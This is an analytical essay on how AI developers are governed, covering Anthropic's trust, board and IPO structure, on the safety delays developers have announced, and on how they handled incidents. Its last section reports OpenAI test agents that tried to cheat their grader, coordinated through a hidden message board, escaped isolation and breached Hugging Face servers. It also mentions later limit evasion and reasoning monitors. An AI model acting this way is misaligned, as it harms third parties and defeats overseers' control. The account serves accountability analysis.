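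But the law rarely forces directors to choose the public's interest. In Delaware, they satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so a person harmed by a model can't use this law to sue. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

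Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. It is meant to have five trustees. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the trustees hold no shares in the company. The others include Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trustees are distinguished and mostly unconnected with the AI industry, but they will need specialist help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

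The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to work through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), describes the seven-seat board as it stood in early October. Holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders elected one director, and the trust elected four.

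The trust had the right to fill four board seats, enough for a majority, but it had left one empty since May, when a director resigned. Its directors therefore held only three of the six votes. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive break ties, so if the board had split evenly over releasing a model, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter, provided he had no conflict of interest.

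### What changed when Anthropic went public

The November offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, or roughly 5 per cent of the company at the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that Reuters had expected in October. The new shareholders have little say in how Anthropic is run, because the company issued a single share to a firm owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the special share, the founders could have lost control of these votes.

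Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of the founders is enough, four people can outvote every other shareholder. Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story republished by The Standard.

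Anthropic's prospectus still says that the trust's directors will form a majority, but the trust can no longer freely choose all four.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Early October 2026 | As described for the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust chooses alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| Trust nominates, but a board committee must consent | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders elect | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

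The board's nominating committee must consent to the seventh director's appointment, and the Associated Press expected the founders to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a founder help decide whom the trust may appoint.

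Suppose Dario Amodei wanted to release a dangerous model and the three directors elected by shareholders supported him. If the trust's three directors opposed it, the seventh would decide. The trust could replace any of its own three who gave way, but it couldn't remove the seventh without the committee's consent. This protects a director who sides with the founders. It could also protect an independent director, because the committee can block a removal but apparently can't carry one out alone. Much therefore depends on who gets the seventh seat, and on whether the founders would accept someone likely to vote against them.

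The trust's directors also need to hear about the danger. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are currently Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a regulated company tests a risky product. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee needs its own advisers and a way for worried staff to reach it without going through the Amodeis.

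### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish how large the majority had to be. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Swiss republication of a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the trust's rules were still undisclosed.

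Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters but pays them nothing. The number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that employees lose these voting shares if they join a competitor.

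OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic has given a similar alliance of leaders and staff a formal vote. There is a reasonable case for this, because trustees can also make mistakes or fall under someone's influence, and people who have pledged their shares to charity have less reason to put the share price first. But when the chief executive is wrong and his staff agree with him, which is the situation the trust is meant for, the vote could remove the only people able to stop him.

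When enough of the founders have left, their special share and the employees' voting shares will expire, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But if Amodei is right about how soon powerful AI could arrive, most of the dangerous decisions will come while the founders are still in charge, before the trust gains its full strength.

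### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term. It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders could differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. These warnings make it harder for investors who later complain about a delay to claim they weren't told.

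The filing is less cautious about what Anthropic intends to build. In thezvi's reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and presents slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Its future revenue therefore depends on the work its directors may most need to stop.

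Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public benefit status. The founders and employees would bear part of that loss, since most of their wealth is in the shares. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their personal incentive to keep the share price up but doesn't remove it.

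### How suppliers and lenders gain influence

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it had influence because OpenAI depended on its computers and because it could hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic's suppliers are in a similar position. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 per cent. But Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose both sales and funding.

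Broadcom has agreed to rent chips to Anthropic and to accept up to $42 billion of the payment as debt instead of cash. Interest is normally 9 per cent a year and is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe about $3.9 billion more after a year, whether or not it released a new model in that time.

Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. These contracts make any long halt expensive, though they don't give suppliers a vote on safety. Directors who would never accept an instruction from Google could still reject a halt because the company couldn't pay its bills during one.

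For now, Anthropic could afford a fairly long delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share offering. That would cover two to three years of the cloud payments if they were evenly spread and the company had no other costs. It could also keep selling its existing models while it held back a new one. If its leaders claimed this year that a delay of several months would ruin the company, outsiders would have good reason to doubt them. The claim would become more believable as Anthropic's computing commitments grew, and thezvi already puts the total at about $800 billion.

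### The case for outside money and a public listing

Anthropic's defence is that it needs capital to stay at the frontier. A company that accepted only donations would be easier to govern but would soon fall behind, as OpenAI's founders discovered. If having a careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer, some outside influence over that developer may be acceptable.

This argument justifies raising money, but not every condition attached to it. A company that says it needs capital to be careful should at least try to negotiate terms that allow this. Anthropic has shown that large investors will accept shares without votes. It could also ask them to suspend revenue targets while a model is on hold for safety reasons.

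Going public also forces a company to disclose more. Gadinis thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure, because investors will keep asking questions and the company will want their trust. On 7 October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which had been secret for three years. The company filed it 19 days later because it wanted to sell shares to the public.

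Securities law protects investors, however, and some facts matter much more to the public than to investors. For example, a test showing that a model sometimes tries to deceive its overseers may not affect this year's profits. Anthropic could disclose some of these facts in its yearly public benefit report. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's own progress and ends with a commentary by the trust. Readers of future editions can check whether the trustees ever criticise a decision or report that managers withheld information from them.

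### Developers controlled by their founders or a parent company

At the other leading developers, outsiders have less formal power over safety or reveal less about it.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who could stop a release the leader wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, which appoints the board | The foundation's safety and security committee |
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders share control of the board | Any four of the seven directors |
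| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, in which Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Google's and Alphabet's managers or Alphabet's board |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Nobody with power independent of Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Nobody with power independent of Zuckerberg |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its founders and private investors, on terms it hasn't published | Not publicly known |

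Hassabis is easier to overrule than Zuckerberg or Musk, because he reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. But Pichai could use that authority to demand a release as well as to delay one. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never said who was on it. DeepMind also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. Alphabet's structure prevents Hassabis from acting alone, but it doesn't make anyone likely to overrule him for the sake of safety.

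xAI was a public benefit corporation when Musk founded it but had given up that status by May 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX now owns it. Directors at SpaceX or Meta can argue with Musk or Zuckerberg, and a regulator or court can constrain them, but other shareholders can't outvote either man.

A founder who can't lose a shareholder vote can delay a product for a year even if investors complain. Anthropic has borrowed this protection, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares its share classes with those used by Zuckerberg, Musk and the New York Times. But the same protection makes a founder harder to stop when he wants to take a risk, so anyone who trusts a developer because of it is relying on the founder's character.

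Safe Superintelligence has no products to rush out, so it avoids some of the pressure other companies face. But it hasn't explained who could remove Sutskever, who has run it since 2025. He took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, so he knows that a board can try to remove a leader and fail.

### What a binding structure would need

The simplest improvement would be to require an independent safety committee to approve each new frontier model before the company releases it or its staff use it widely for AI research. At present, a director who is worried about a model usually has to persuade colleagues to stop it. Under this rule, the company would have to hold the model back if managers hid the evidence or the committee couldn't agree.

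The committee would need to see test results at the same time as the chief executive, and to employ its own technical staff. Employees would have to be free to contact it directly without risking punishment under a confidentiality agreement. The chief executive, founders and investors should not be able to dismiss its members or cut its budget. A court or an independent appointing body could remove a member for misconduct, but not for blocking a model.

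A company could also prepare for the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board. It could keep enough cash to pay its suppliers for a year and negotiate contracts that suspend revenue targets and penalties during a safety halt. It could name a temporary chief executive in advance and promise employees that a halt wouldn't cancel a planned share sale. The committee should give staff its reasons within a day or two, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's directors had made none of these preparations when they dismissed Altman.

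Such a committee could be too cautious, or could abuse its power. To guard against this, each halt could expire after 90 days unless the committee renewed it and published its reasons. An outside technical panel could hear appeals. Shareholders could still vote to abolish the committee, but only after a year's notice and never while a halt was in force.

Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt most of these rules by amending their charters and contracts. OpenAI is closer on halting releases, because its committee already has that power, while Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from management. Zuckerberg and Musk would first have to give up some of their control.

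## Checking what developers gave up for safety

Even a chief executive whom nobody can overrule may decide to slow down, and developers cite such decisions as proof that they are careful. To judge such a decision, a reader can estimate what the company gave up, look for other motives, check whether the company later reversed the decision, and compare what it gave up with what it was spending to go faster.

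In February 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic gave up only a few days, but it had no obvious commercial reason to wait. This is good evidence that the company would check a specific warning under pressure, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the danger.

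### The six-week delay

Anthropic's newest sacrifice is larger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He said Anthropic needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

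Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, when one developer's model can complete 12-hour tasks, a rival six weeks behind would have a model that can complete tasks of about nine and a half hours.

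While the pretraining run is delayed, Anthropic's staff can still test new methods on smaller models, improve the models they have already trained, and use the chips set aside for the run. The new model will benefit from whatever they learn. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the lost time this recovers, so the table shows how much of its lead Anthropic would lose to the delay under three assumptions.

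| Lead over the nearest rival | Nothing recovered (6 weeks lost) | A third recovered (4 weeks lost) | Two thirds recovered (2 weeks lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | 46% | 23% |
| 3 months | 46% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 months | 35% | 23% | 12% |

How much a company gives up by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much this autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI, though the public would still gain the extra time.

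The cost of a delay can also be roughly estimated in money. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million at that rate. That is a lot to spend on a precaution, but only about 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

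Anthropic also had a business reason to wait, because theft of the weights would damage the company as well as public safety. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether it had finished one group of models and reached a natural gap before the next. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so this is possible. Someone replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

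Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a republished Reuters story. It said then that it had put back pretraining of a new model for more than a month to protect against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, complains that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to the public as safety leadership afterwards. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, as the newsletter concedes, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the original start date and for when its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining.

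Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published the essay, so investors didn't seem to mind it. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the essay.

In the meantime, Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause could cost Anthropic more than the pretraining delay, because it holds back products the company could otherwise sell now.

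Moving staff may be the most useful part of the announcement. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people is roughly 2 per cent of its workforce of about 5,300, but probably a larger share of those who can do frontier research. While they work on safety, they can't spend the six-week delay making models more capable, which makes the lost time harder to recover. But Anthropic can move them back whenever it likes, and some of their security work also protects its trade secrets.

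### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety can start sooner, once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as his own company's wait.

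The difference matters more than it appears to from those percentages. If a company trains a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait gives its capability researchers 46 days to use each model before the next one arrives, while a 60-day wait would keep them a full generation behind. That pace is realistic, since Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect was small because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would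 provide only about four months.

These figures may also explain why Anthropic didn't adopt the 60-day wait on its own. A 126-day delay would probably use up its whole lead, while a 37-day delay would use about 40 per cent of a three-month lead. The shorter wait is therefore reasonable for a company that insists on staying at the frontier, but it is not what Amodei thinks safety requires.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total at most 84 days.

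Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and says Anthropic could lengthen it. A longer wait would be better evidence of care than another essay, especially if Anthropic adopted it before any law required one. The company would also have to show that it was following the rule. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and has not promised to publish a log of which projects used the new model.

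### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good answers, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

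Its agents' attack on Hugging Face led to the August pause, and an agent that evaded limits on its internet access led to the one in September. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to stop even if it cared little about extinction. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and tighter regulation. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay, which would make it better evidence of foresight. (It had reacted to failures too, by pausing higher-risk reinforcement learning after its own models broke into outside systems.)

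OpenAI's September pause was more demanding in another respect. It stopped several kinds of work on the company's best models at once, whereas Anthropic delayed a single run and left its researchers free to do almost everything else. OpenAI therefore had fewer ways to recover the lost time, though it could continue with weaker models. How much OpenAI gave up depends mainly on how long the pause lasted. The two-week pause in August was a third as long as Anthropic's delay.

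On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Giving up a finished flagship is expensive, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, which businesses may not want on their computers. A month later, thezvi was already expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI soon releases a better-behaved successor, it will have lost only a few months of sales.

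OpenAI also says it has moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety. To assess that, outsiders would need to know the total, what counts as safety work, and how much of it OpenAI was doing before. A company can raise the share it gives to safety while doing far more of everything else. If OpenAI doubled its computing power in a year and gave 10 per cent of the new total to safety, it would still have at least 1.8 times as much for other work as it had before. Given what happened to its 2023 promise to the Superalignment team, OpenAI should publish the number of chip-hours this time.

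### Models withheld from the public

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a personal blog post. At the time, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models broadly.

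Amodei thinks the decision probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, including $11.6 billion from April to June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If revenue was even within each quarter, the company took in roughly $11 billion from February to May, so a model that raised sales by 10 per cent would have brought in about $1.1 billion more. The figure could be much higher, because a company with the best model might attract many more customers. It could also be lower if Anthropic didn't have enough chips to offer a large new model to everyone.

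The delay is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because it lasted about four months, the danger was specific, and the partners used the time to protect other people. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so access was less secure than the company intended. If the new safeguards worked, the June release was consistent with Anthropic's decision to withhold the models until it had better safeguards.

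Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop a company from using it to build the next one. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and the most capable models the company's researchers use are unreleased. Delaying a release therefore protects the public from misuse by customers, but it may do nothing to slow recursive self-improvement.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access. According to thezvi, the model was still being evaluated at the end of October. He guessed that it was no match for Claude Opus 5.5, because Google would otherwise have boasted about it. If he is right, a wide release would have won Google few customers, so holding the model back cost it little. Google also has a large advertising business to fund a delay, so losing the same revenue is a smaller sacrifice for it than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

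Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. One company's voluntary delay is weak support for that view because it doesn't bind the others. Meta also had a more immediate reason for caution, because a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test, which Meta disclosed in August. Without the original release date, outsiders can't estimate how much Meta gave up by delaying.

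### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. The company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too.

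The contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The larger danger was that customers would leave to avoid offending the government. Amodei wrote in October that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future". Anthropic still listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors that month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

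Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so its dispute with the government didn't do the damage it had reason to fear. Refusing the government may even have attracted some customers and recruits. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on this when it refused, and a sacrifice should be judged by the loss the company expected when it made the decision. The refusal is also easy to verify, because the government imposed the penalty publicly.

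The refusal is more limited as evidence about AGI, because the two restrictions concern what people might do with an obedient system. It is good evidence that Anthropic will resist some dangerous uses of its models even when a powerful customer insists, but it has little bearing on whether the company would stop training a model it might be unable to control.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions that he thought conflicted with its claim to be careful. Amodei answered him at length.

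| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on using AI to speed up research | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| Abandoning the promise to pause alone; writing a weaker safety framework for California | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed a misconfigured test for Claude's hacking; the comment about safety from "second place"; a draft bill that would override some state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

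Amodei therefore conceded three of the nine, but he thought a company moving quickly was bound to make some mistakes. He noted that Calvin had already acknowledged the detailed reports Anthropic publishes on the dangers of its models.

His answer about ordinary business is the weakest, because a company that has decided the field is moving too fast can reduce spending it approved earlier.

He then gave his own list of choices that had been expensive for Anthropic and good for safety, including the Mythos delay, the dispute with the Defense Department, and the company's strict biological filters. The filters are persuasive evidence because Anthropic keeps losing business because of them and, according to Amodei, has spent months trying to reduce the number of harmless requests they block.

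Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, even those operating through other countries. This gives up revenue, but it also makes Anthropic's models harder for Chinese developers to copy. Amodei says such copying isn't a major commercial threat. Anthropic's motives for supporting limits on chip exports are similarly mixed, since its support has caused trouble with suppliers it depends on, but the limits would also hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei's other examples were the company's support for regulation when it was unpopular and its public warnings and reports.

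Mowshowitz accepts that these choices required substantial sacrifices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, some of which the public can't easily see. He also thinks a company could be the best available and still not be good enough.

Calvin and Amodei can both be right because their lists mostly concern different things. In Amodei's examples, Anthropic lost sales or political goodwill but could largely continue its own research. Calvin's strongest examples concern the speed of that research. Amodei's November measures address Calvin's point more directly than anything on the October list because they slow development of the next model.

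### What the companies spend on going faster

Anthropic's financial commitments are far larger than anything it has given up. In November it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September, or about $1.4 billion a week. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier.

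Some of the deals came after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A $63 billion deal to lease chips to Anthropic became public on 26 October, the day its prospectus revealed the pretraining delay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

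A long safety delay could reduce Anthropic's sales and raise its borrowing costs, because the interest on its debt to Broadcom rises from 9 to 13 per cent if it misses certain revenue conditions.

Counting all this spending as acceleration would be unfair, because Anthropic uses many of its chips to answer customers' questions and can use others for safety research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Most of that acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, which Anthropic's business plan depends on.

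Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). A year at that pace produces as much progress as about 99 weeks at the old one, a gain of 47 weeks. A six-week delay would lose about 11 of those weeks, or a quarter of the gain, if nothing was recovered. If smaller-scale research recovered two thirds of the lost time, the delay would lose less than a tenth of the gain. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the acceleration with Amodei's requests for restraint. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't make a much better estimate.

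Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it has published a prospectus. OpenAI's are less visible because it has postponed its own listing until next year. That doesn't mean it is spending less on speed, since it is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fair comparison would require each developer to report how many chip-hours and researchers it devotes to capabilities and to safety, and how those numbers changed after it announced a pause.

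## Checking how developers handled their own incidents

Incidents show whether a company notices problems in time and whether it is honest about embarrassing ones. Promises and announced delays are weaker evidence of this because the company chooses when to make them, and it can't choose when its safeguards fail. For each incident, a reader can ask who detected it, how long it took those affected and the public to hear about it, how the company explained it, what the company changed, and whether it happened again.

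### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another.

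In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. They work at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Some agents had been given impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave each other notes in an internal service meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

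Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read that the scoring program might also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

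Hugging Face itself detected the attack and was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network led its staff to the agents, which had by then broken into one of the company's computing clusters. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

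OpenAI therefore acted quickly once it knew. But it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

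### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI acted quickly in those last two days, but it looks much less competent in the weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI's own timeline gives the dates.

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left the first note asking other agents for help.
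- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board.
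- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, and by the next day agents had regained access to the internet.

Other people at OpenAI had seen the message board weeks before the July outage, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about it or understand its importance. To fix that problem, the company needed a rule that such reports go to someone with the authority to stop the work; a better barrier around the tests would not have fixed it.

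OpenAI changed one part of its explanation, the description of the main model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the model an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the second makes the danger sound further from OpenAI's products. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check whether the model would have contributed to products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for them.

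OpenAI also described the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own evidence makes that hard to accept. The behaviour behind the attack, though less extreme, had been growing for weeks. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more often as training went on, and that their more serious unauthorised exchanges had also become more common.

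OpenAI was more direct in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calling the attack a "warning shot" and admitting that early signs should have led to a faster response. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

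OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the result is weaker evidence of whether they would catch a different one. OpenAI had also been using similar monitors elsewhere before July but hadn't applied them to these tests.

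In a similar incident in September, an agent evaded its internet limits despite the new controls, prompting OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI responded far more forcefully than it had in June.

### Anthropic's four cases

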